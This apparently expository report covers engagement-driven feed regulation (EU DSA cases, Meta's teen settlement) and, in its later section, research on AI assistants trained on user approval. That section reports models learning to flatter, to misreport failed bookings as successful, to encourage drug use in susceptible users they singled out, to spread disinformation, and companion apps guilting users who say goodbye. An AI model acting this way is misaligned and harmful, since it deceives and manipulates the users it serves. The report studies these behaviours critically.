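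The changes in the EU have lasted better because the law requires them. When the DSA's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, TikTok and Meta kept their defaults but gave European users alternatives. TikTok let them switch to a feed of videos popular in their area and elsewhere, and Meta let them limit Stories and Reels to accounts they followed, newest first.

TikTok quickly gave up the rewards scheme in its TikTok Lite app, where it had little at stake. It launched the app in France and Spain in spring 2024, offering people points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The DSA requires a risk assessment before a launch like this. The Commission opened a case on 22 April and threatened to suspend the scheme, and TikTok suspended it two days later. In August, the company made a binding commitment never to bring it back in the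 EU. The scheme rewarded people for engagement but did not alter the ranking, so ending it left TikTok's main product unchanged. The Commission has been investigating that product since February 2024 and has still not reached a final decision.

From 2023, Meta offered a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, but people who chose it were returned to the profiled feed after they closed the app or moved to another part of it. Meta had technically met the duty to provide an option, but the resetting made it tiresome to use. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and the judge considered the resetting a dark pattern of the kind the DSA bans. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it refused.

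### Changes nobody demanded

YouTube's early history is the best evidence against the critics' claim. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, those with misleading titles and thumbnails did well. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, who ran its recommendations, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20 per cent and that YouTube kept the change anyway. It later began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. The company calls time spent on videos that earned four or five stars "valued watchtime".

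Goodrow also described a test from before the 2019 announcement. YouTube had started to demote tabloid-style videos in 2015, and watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months.

The switch to watch time is limited evidence against the claim. It reduced views on YouTube, but it replaced one measure of engagement with another, and longer viewing makes room for more advertisements. The surveys are stronger evidence, because they let people give a low rating to a video that held their attention. YouTube has not published how much weight the surveys carry, so outsiders can't tell how it ranks a video that people find compelling but rate badly.

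In early 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5 per cent. But the company was under heavy criticism at the time, and its own staff feared that users would gradually leave, so this isn't a clear example of a company voluntarily giving up engagement.

In 2019 Instagram began testing hidden like counts, though no court or regulator had asked it to. In 2021 it left the counts visible and gave people a setting to hide them, explaining that some users liked having them hidden and others found it annoying. A legal settlement will now make hidden counts the default for American teenagers.

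The list of known changes is surely a biased sample, too. Platforms alter their ranking all the time, and most changes get no announcement, news story or lawsuit, while those that follow a scandal get all three. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company makes 100 changes that benefit users, 90 voluntarily and ten under pressure, and journalists report three of the 90 and eight of the ten. Eight of the 11 reported changes would then be forced ones, although the company made 90 of the 100 willingly.

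A second difficulty is that large platforms have faced some kind of outside pressure continuously since about 2016. Almost any change since then came after criticism, so timing alone can't show that criticism caused it.

Judging by the record, platforms change their ranking voluntarily when the change helps, or at least does not hurt, the measure they care about most. Changes that limit engagement for the user's sake are rarer, and those that have lasted were mostly backed by law. Facebook's 2018 change, which reduced viewing time, is a partial exception, and there may be others unknown outside the companies.

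### The American verdicts and settlement

In the United States, the pressure has come mainly from courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over how the products are designed and what companies said about them.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of the young woman whose lawyer had questioned Zuckerberg. The features at issue included infinite scroll and autoplay, according to Scientific American. *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) puts the damages at $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. Meta is appealing. The $6 million total is trivial for either company, but thousands of similar claims are pending.

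A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties, $5,000 for each violation. On 6 August, a court there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm and limited accounts held by under-18s to 90 hours a month, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising. Meta is challenging these judgments too.

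The largest case began with a leak. According to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, the states' investigation followed reports in 2021, first in The Wall Street Journal, about Meta's research on teenage girls. Twenty-nine states sued in 2023, and a trial involving four of them opened in Oakland in August 2026. Meta settled before the end of the second week, while Zuckerberg was still due to testify.

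The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) says the settlement talks lasted more than two years. The two sides had therefore been negotiating long before the jury sat, but it took the trial to get them to sign. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts thought nearly impossible.

The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay them about $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms. Meta's figure of $18 billion is higher because Texas reached a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Each year, even the maximum payment comes to less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The company admitted no wrongdoing. New Mexico had already won its own case,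 and Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the deal too weak, according to the Free Speech Center.

The judge approved the agreement on 26 August. These are its main terms for users under 18 in the participating states:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram by default, which only a parent can extend |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. and no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
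| School hours | No notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays in term time |
| Interruptions | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use, and pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day |
| Feed | The option of a chronological feed of accounts the teenager follows |
| Autoplay | A setting to turn it off, which a parent can make compulsory |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
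| Filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Repetitive content | Measures to interrupt long runs of posts on subjects such as weight or emotional distress |

Videos of at least 22 minutes and messages don't count towards the two-hour limit. Meta must introduce the pauses and the optional feed by late December 2026 and most of the rest by late February 2027. It must also estimate users' ages and meet set error rates, because none of the limits works if a 14-year-old can pass for 19. The time limit and the night block last five years, while most other terms last ten.

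News reports disagree about whether the agreement restricts infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that the feed never ends. Rossini counts it among the features that the agreement curbs, and Hughes (2026) writes in *US states celebrate changes to Meta's features through settlement* that teenagers will no longer be able to scroll endlessly. But in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King of Stanford University says that the agreement leaves infinite scroll alone. The consent judgment supports King, because although it interrupts scrolling and eventually cuts off access, the feed can keep loading as before within the two hours. Autoplay also stays on until a teenager or parent turns it off.

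The settlement changes Meta's ranking least. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the chronological feed is optional and that Meta may still use behavioural data to hold teenagers' attention. EPIC adds that many of the terms repeat state laws or protections that Meta already claimed to offer. Some of the settlement's value is therefore that it makes promises enforceable.

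The chronological feed is optional, but Meta must ask each new teenage user about it within ten days of identifying the account and every 90 days after that, unless the user turns the reminders off. Meta may not preselect an answer or make one more prominent, and it must present the question separately from other settings. This is much closer to explicit consent to personalised ranking than accepting the terms of service, though teenagers still learn nothing from it about how the ranking might change them. Being asked may also lead more of them to switch, much as guidance led most adults in *Digital Addiction* to set time limits.

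Meta's time limit will probably reduce use more than TikTok's screen-time prompt, because only a parent can extend Meta's limit, while teenagers could dismiss TikTok's prompt with a passcode. Meta's limit does not change what the feed contains in the first two hours.

An independent auditor will check compliance, with access to Meta's staff, documents and raw data. Only summaries of the auditor's reports will be public. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents are therefore unlikely to see the data they would need to judge the platform.

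### The Commission's cases

The European Commission has gone further into the ranking but has so far imposed less. It can fine a very large platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue under the DSA. Before it does so, it issues preliminary findings, which the company can contest. Three sets of findings in 2026 concern design or ranking:

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender |
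| 10 July | Meta | The same group of features on Facebook and Instagram |
| 6 November | TikTok | Feeds that repeat harmful kinds of content |

In February, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm its users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the finding categorically false (Particle News, *EU issues preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*). The July finding against Meta listed features similar to those in the American lawsuits, in which Meta has denied that its design harmed anyone unlawfully.

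The November finding concerns which videos TikTok recommends. Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*) that it was the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations and, as far as they knew, the first in the world. They deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as diaries of what someone eats in a day, which are harmless individually but may be harmful when a user sees hundreds in a row.

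The investigators worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to analyse about 20,000 videos, and also obtained internal documents. They concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that the button's effect did not always last. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which is sensible but also prevents other researchers from checking the work.

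Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that Article 34 of the DSA requires a platform to assess the risks its design creates, and Article 35 requires it to take reasonable and effective measures against them. TikTok had identified some of the risks in its assessments, but the Commission thought it had not analysed them properly or done enough about them. Isola adds that the reasoning would apply to other very large platforms with similar feeds.

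*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for and to stop relying on viewing time. This could help someone recovering from an eating disorder if, as Griffiths and colleagues suspected, watch time fills their feed with dieting videos, since people can't easily stop themselves from lingering on a video.

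But viewing time is the one signal that every video produces, while likes, survey answers and button presses are scarce. Without it, TikTok would learn new users' interests more slowly and might serve users who rarely like or comment badly. Stated preferences also have faults, as when X users asked for posts from their own political side. The Commission's proposal is also untested, at least in public. An experiment that removed viewing time from the ranking for some users would show whether harmful sequences became less common and how much those users lost in other ways.

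TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from the German Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts these as the fifth preliminary findings against the company, with no far-reaching consequences so far. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and access to data, not ranking.

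The Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. It would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. Because of the word "solely", a company might be able to comply by adding one survey question to its formula, without changing much.

### Why changes come late

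Part of the explanation is that a company testing a new ranking can see a loss of engagement within days, but a reduction in harm may take years to appear. Suppose a company tries a safer ranking on a million people for two weeks and compares them with a million others. If people open the app 20 times on average in that period, with a standard deviation of 20, a 1 per cent fall in visits would be about seven times the standard error, too large to attribute plausibly to chance.

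Now suppose that the old ranking contributes to a serious harm that affects one user in 10,000 each year, and that the new one prevents a fifth of these cases. In two weeks, the company would expect about four cases in the group with the old ranking and three in the group with the new one. Even after a year, it would expect 100 and 80, a difference that could still be due to chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why a team that judges changes by short tests will tend to miss the benefit of a safer ranking even when it notices the drawbacks.

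This only partly excuses the companies. They can survey people about milder problems, such as regret or lost sleep, which are common enough to measure quickly. Facebook surveyed people about posts that were "bad for the world" and still chose the weaker remedy, which protected the number of visits.

A control group is the best way to find out whether a protection works, but it can also leave people unprotected. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the death of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had built changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users, who had not agreed to go without them. The boy was in that group. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him.

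Competition is another cause. If only one platform limits how much teenagers use it, some of the hours it gives up go to rivals, along with the advertising income. The teenagers' friends may follow them, and an app is worth much less to people once their friends have left. The company can then lose more than it would from the limit alone.

Meta's settlement is an attempt to deal with this problem. Meta (2026) says it will pay the last 30 per cent, about $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pay a matching sum. The agreement itself also requires Snap to adopt the restrictions, but not to match the money. If all three join, Meta's limit tightens to one hour per app and two hours in total, the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the terms last the full ten years.

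Meta and the states both gain if other platforms accept the same limits. Meta would then owe about $500 million more a year, a quarter of 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue, which may be a good price for restricting its competitors. The states would receive that money only if the other platforms joined, which gives them a reason to pursue Google and TikTok. If a state later gives one of these companies an easier deal on the main restrictions, Meta gets easier terms as well. A popular new app could also undo the arrangement, although the definition of a new competitor excludes AI chatbots.

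The design of the settlement shows that Meta's negotiators took the competition problem seriously, or at least found it a useful argument, but not that competition caused the earlier delays. Some changes that Facebook put off did it no measurable harm, such as setting the angry reaction's weight in ranking to zero, and a company doesn't need its rivals to cooperate before making changes like that. Caution about seeming to take political sides and a habit of treating any fall in the main metric as a failure explain such cases better.

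Pressure on platforms is delayed because outsiders lack data. Five years passed between the newspaper reports on Meta's research and the settlement, and the states needed court powers to see the files. The Commission spent two and a half years developing its methods for testing TikTok. During those years, a company could answer most criticism by pointing out that its critics had no access to the evidence.

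Settlements can prolong the problem. Rossini notes that trials create public records and that this one stopped before much of the evidence came out. Meta has announced an independent research foundation that would receive data from consenting users, which could help. But PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement or the judgment, so the states may be unable to require it.

### Objections to regulating ranking

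In the United States, the main legal objection to regulating ranking is that ranking is speech. Platforms argue that they exercise a constitutional right when they order a feed, as a newspaper editor does when choosing the front page. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards. It expressly left open whether the argument also covers feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

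Engagement-based ranking falls between the two, because it responds to users' behaviour through weights that the company often sets to favour or discourage certain kinds of content. The same formula can therefore partly reflect both the company's choices and what the user wanted. A company that wants constitutional protection has a reason to stress its choices, but when somebody sues it over a harmful feed, it does better to say that the system only reflected what the user wanted.

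Courts have started to rule on how far states can regulate feeds. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states let most of a California law on "addictive feeds" for minors stand but blocked its rule on hiding like counts. On 5 August 2026, a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, according to PPC Land. Meta has now agreed to hide like counts in its settlement, so states can obtain by agreement what a legislature may not be able to impose. Settling also means that no court has to decide whether the restrictions are constitutional.

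The objection has more force when a regulator cares which topics people see. In some videos about sadness, people describe their own depression, and some viewers find these comforting. A platform that fears a fine might rank all videos about sadness lower. The Commission's officials stress that they don't want TikTok to remove anything, but leaving a video online makes little difference if nobody is shown it. Rules about signals and controls are safer in this respect than rules about topics. For example, a regulator can require platforms to let users say what they want more or less of without deciding whether a video is too sad.

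The other serious objection is that the evidence of harm is too weak to justify the remedies. In the best experiments, leaving Facebook or Instagram had small average effects, and the participants were adults. Scientific American reports that some research finds an addictive effect comparable to gambling, while other studies find higher well-being among young people who use social media in moderation than among those who don't use it. The second finding may only mean that sociable teenagers are both happier and online more often, but much of the evidence of harm is open to the same kind of doubt.

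The court cases don't settle this. A jury that finds a design negligent has decided about one person, on the evidence the two sides chose to present. A settlement decides even less, since both sides compromise, as Calvert (2026) observes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. Meta may have paid because it expected to lose, or because it wanted to avoid a small chance of an enormous penalty.

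However, a small average effect can still include serious harm to a few people, and a company with billions of users can do a lot of damage even when the rate of harm is too low for an ordinary experiment to detect. The DSA allows for this by not requiring the Commission to prove that a feed injured a particular person. That standard suits a field where the companies hold most of the evidence, but it also makes it easier for the Commission to order a remedy that turns out to have no effect.

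Time limits could fail if teenagers switch to other apps, as adults mostly did when they gave up Facebook for the deactivation study. Meta makes the same argument when it urges TikTok and YouTube to join the settlement. The argument suits Meta's commercial interests, but the study supports it.

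## Experiments on AI assistants tuned to user approval or engagement

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes replies instead of ranking posts, but its developer still has to decide what counts as a good reply. If the developer favours replies that users approve of, or that keep them talking, the assistant has an objective much like a feed's. Some researchers have tested the effects by training models on simulated users. Others have studied companies' products or measured how people react to different styles of reply.

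### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good replies, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the company scores them with reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves, much as the weights on likes and comments affect what a feed shows.

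A small difference in approval can produce a large change in behaviour. In the simplest mathematical account of this training, the developer maximises reward but also charges the model a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from its starting point. For two kinds of reply, the result is:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 per cent of its replies, and users approve of 60 per cent of flattering replies and 50 per cent of frank ones. If approval is the only reward and β is 0.1, training raises the share of flattering replies to 40 per cent. With β at 0.05 the share reaches 65 per cent, and at 0.02 it reaches 97 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that training can make a model much more flattering even when users only slightly prefer flattery.

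The process matches a ranker's in some steps and differs in others:

| Step | Ranked feed | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Posts that people have already made | A new reply, written for this user |
| Evidence of success | Clicks, comments, watch time | Thumbs-up, ratings, longer conversations, return visits |
| Prediction | The chance of each reaction to a post | Often a second model that estimates how highly people would rate a reply |
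| Where the weights act | Each time someone opens the feed | Mostly during training |
| Fit to the person | Their engagement history | What they write, plus any stored memory of them |

If a man wants an excuse to drop a friend, a recommendation system can only show him one that somebody has already posted, while a language model can write one to fit his situation. Feedback to a language model can also affect more people. Someone who lingers on a dieting video mostly changes their own feed, but a thumbs-up used in training can change the replies everyone gets, including people who never rate anything.

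### Models trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected approval and good service to come apart:

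- A user wants support for a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, and likes replies that encourage it.
- A user asks for a flight or another booking, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will rate the conversation after deciding.
- A user asks a political question that gives away their own views.

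The model had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost all of these situations. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and theft, telling users that failed bookings had gone through, leaving out the drawbacks of smoking and agreeing with extreme political opinions. The researchers found similar behaviour after training other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

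Most of this behaviour pleases users without changing them. The smoking case comes closer to user tampering, because the model earned its later ratings by changing what the user did. Williams and colleagues concede that the case is unrealistic, since their simulated users always enjoyed the harmful choice. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether a far-sighted model would behave worse.

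Because it is also unrealistic for every user to reward encouragement to take drugs, the researchers repeated the first situation with a mixed population, in which only some users did so and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent were open to manipulation, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encouraged them to take drugs, while it advised everyone else properly. The susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the result held when the researchers removed that cue.

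Ordinary checks could easily miss a model that misbehaves with only a small share of users. If it misbehaves with 2 per cent of them, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. On standard tests for sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same as the original model. Audits of feeds have a similar problem, since an average over all TikTok users would hide what people with eating disorders are shown.

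Two remedies helped only partly. Even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful replies, though they improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but had a side effect. In the booking case, the trained model stopped inventing successful bookings and instead asked users whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

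In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to compete for an audience by writing sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. In each contest, 20 simulated people with different biographies compared two messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the reasons the audience gave.

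These are the results of that version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, in percentage points above 50%. The other columns give the share of messages that a separate AI judge flagged.

| Task | Problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: flagged before and after | Llama: gain | Llama: flagged before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.5 | 0.9%, 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3%, 2.6% |
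| Elections | Disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7%, 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7%, 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7%, 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging harm | 7.5 | 1.6%, 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0%, 1.4% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, yet most of the rates rose. In one case, the trained model put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the source article said at least 78.

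The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9 per cent while its engagement rose. Some of the other headline figures combine results that don't belong together. The abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the rise came from Qwen under a different training method. The changes in sales are also tiny in absolute terms, a handful of pitches in about a thousand.

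When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harm fell slightly. Competition for approval therefore increases only some kinds of bad behaviour, depending on what the audience rewards.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the original. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. This is decent evidence that the gain in persuasion carries over to people. It does not show whether the rise in deception does too, and real customers, unlike simulated ones, can return a watch case that was wrongly described as silicone.

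### Products trained on real users' feedback

Companies were using engagement to select chatbot replies by 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters. The company turned users' behaviour into automatic labels and trained a reward model on them. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, and the system ranked them with the reward model and rejected those with low scores.

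In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and raised retention by more than 30 per cent. The underlying model, GPT-J, was very weak by today's standards, so the effect sizes are only of historical interest. The experiment showed that a company could raise engagement this way with real customers, but it did not establish whether those customers were better off.

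The best-documented case from a major assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory changes and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

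The invented flatterer shows how this can happen. Suppose a second signal rewards accuracy and gives frank replies an extra 0.15, more than the 0.10 advantage flattery has in approval. With β at 0.05, training now cuts flattery from 20 to 8 per cent of replies. If the company then halves the weight on accuracy, flattery rises to 29 per cent, although nobody has decided to reward it and users' tastes have not changed.

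Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found no problem, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval that had helped cause it.

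OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let some volunteers try updates early. Facebook, by comparison, took more than a year to act on its staff's proposal about the angry reaction. But ChatGPT's sycophancy was obvious and embarrassing within days, and a subtler change might have lasted longer.

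This is OpenAI's own account, and it includes no measurements. The company did not publish a test of the thumbs-up signal alone, so the episode is suggestive evidence about training on approval. It is stronger evidence that a company's usual tests can miss such a change.

Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flaws in human ratings can tilt the reward towards agreement, and reports that this tilt predicts which way a model's behaviour drifts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that sycophancy arises mainly in the two stages before training on ratings, next-word prediction and supervised fine-tuning, and adds that blaming users' tastes diverts attention from developers' decisions. Both explanations can be right, since training on ratings may amplify a tendency that it didn't create. But if the second paper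 is right, a sycophantic assistant doesn't prove that its developer trained it for engagement, and removing user ratings from training would not eliminate the sycophancy.

Training can also reduce sycophancy, as OpenAI's remark about its primary reward signal implies. However, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that suppressing the influence of users' opinions in open models can also stop a model from changing its answer when a user gives it a good reason to.

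### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an AI character. Many sell subscriptions or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye. Users who say goodbye tell the app that they are about to leave, unlike people who close a feed. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

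The researchers audited six apps by sending each one 200 farewells after a short chat. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

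The paper's average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31 per cent. The audit tested real products, but a language model wrote the user's side of each chat. The audit also can't show why the apps replied as they did. On several of them, members of the public create the characters, and a character designed to be clingy would produce such replies without any training on engagement. Flourish's result of zero shows that a companion app can let users leave without such replies.

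De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
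|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a described action | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer, though even the most effective one added less than a minute and a half. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In a sample of people who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

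Companies might be discouraged from using the possessive or needy replies, because people who read them were much more inclined to quit. The reply that hinted at one more thing kept people longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but were no more likely to abandon the app. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, this reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. Selecting replies by time spent would quickly favour it, and ordinary figures on customer losses might never show a reason to stop using it.

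### Sycophantic advice

Several experiments test what sycophancy does when people ask for advice about their relationships. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 widely used models, which endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a quarrel, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The forum's rate is zero because of this selection, so it isn't a fair estimate of how often people in general would side with the writer.

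Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported them or took the forum's view. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Telling people whether a reply came from a human or an AI system made no detectable difference, so labelling replies as AI-written would not protect them.

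In two of the experiments, reported in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. On Twitter, by contrast, researchers found that people reacted to angry political posts but did not prefer them. Asking people what they prefer can therefore help a platform reduce such posts, but it would select for flattery in an AI assistant's advice.

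In the imagined quarrels, at least, Cheng and colleagues compared a reply that supported the user with one that told them they were wrong, so the difference between the groups may come partly from the criticism and not only from the flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed this by adding a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters a good deal.

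Their main trial lasted three weeks, with 1,364 American adults. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot ended up:

- less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale
- closer to treating the chatbot as an equal source of advice to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale
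- no different in how much time they spent with others, how well they felt other people understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, or their mood and well-being.

A loss of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery should matter most. The result is still the best evidence so far of an effect that outlasts a single conversation, and it appeared even though the chatbot, unlike many current products, kept no memory between sessions. The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends or high trust in AI. Sycophancy in this trial seemed to influence many users slightly, unlike the severe and narrowly targeted harm in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

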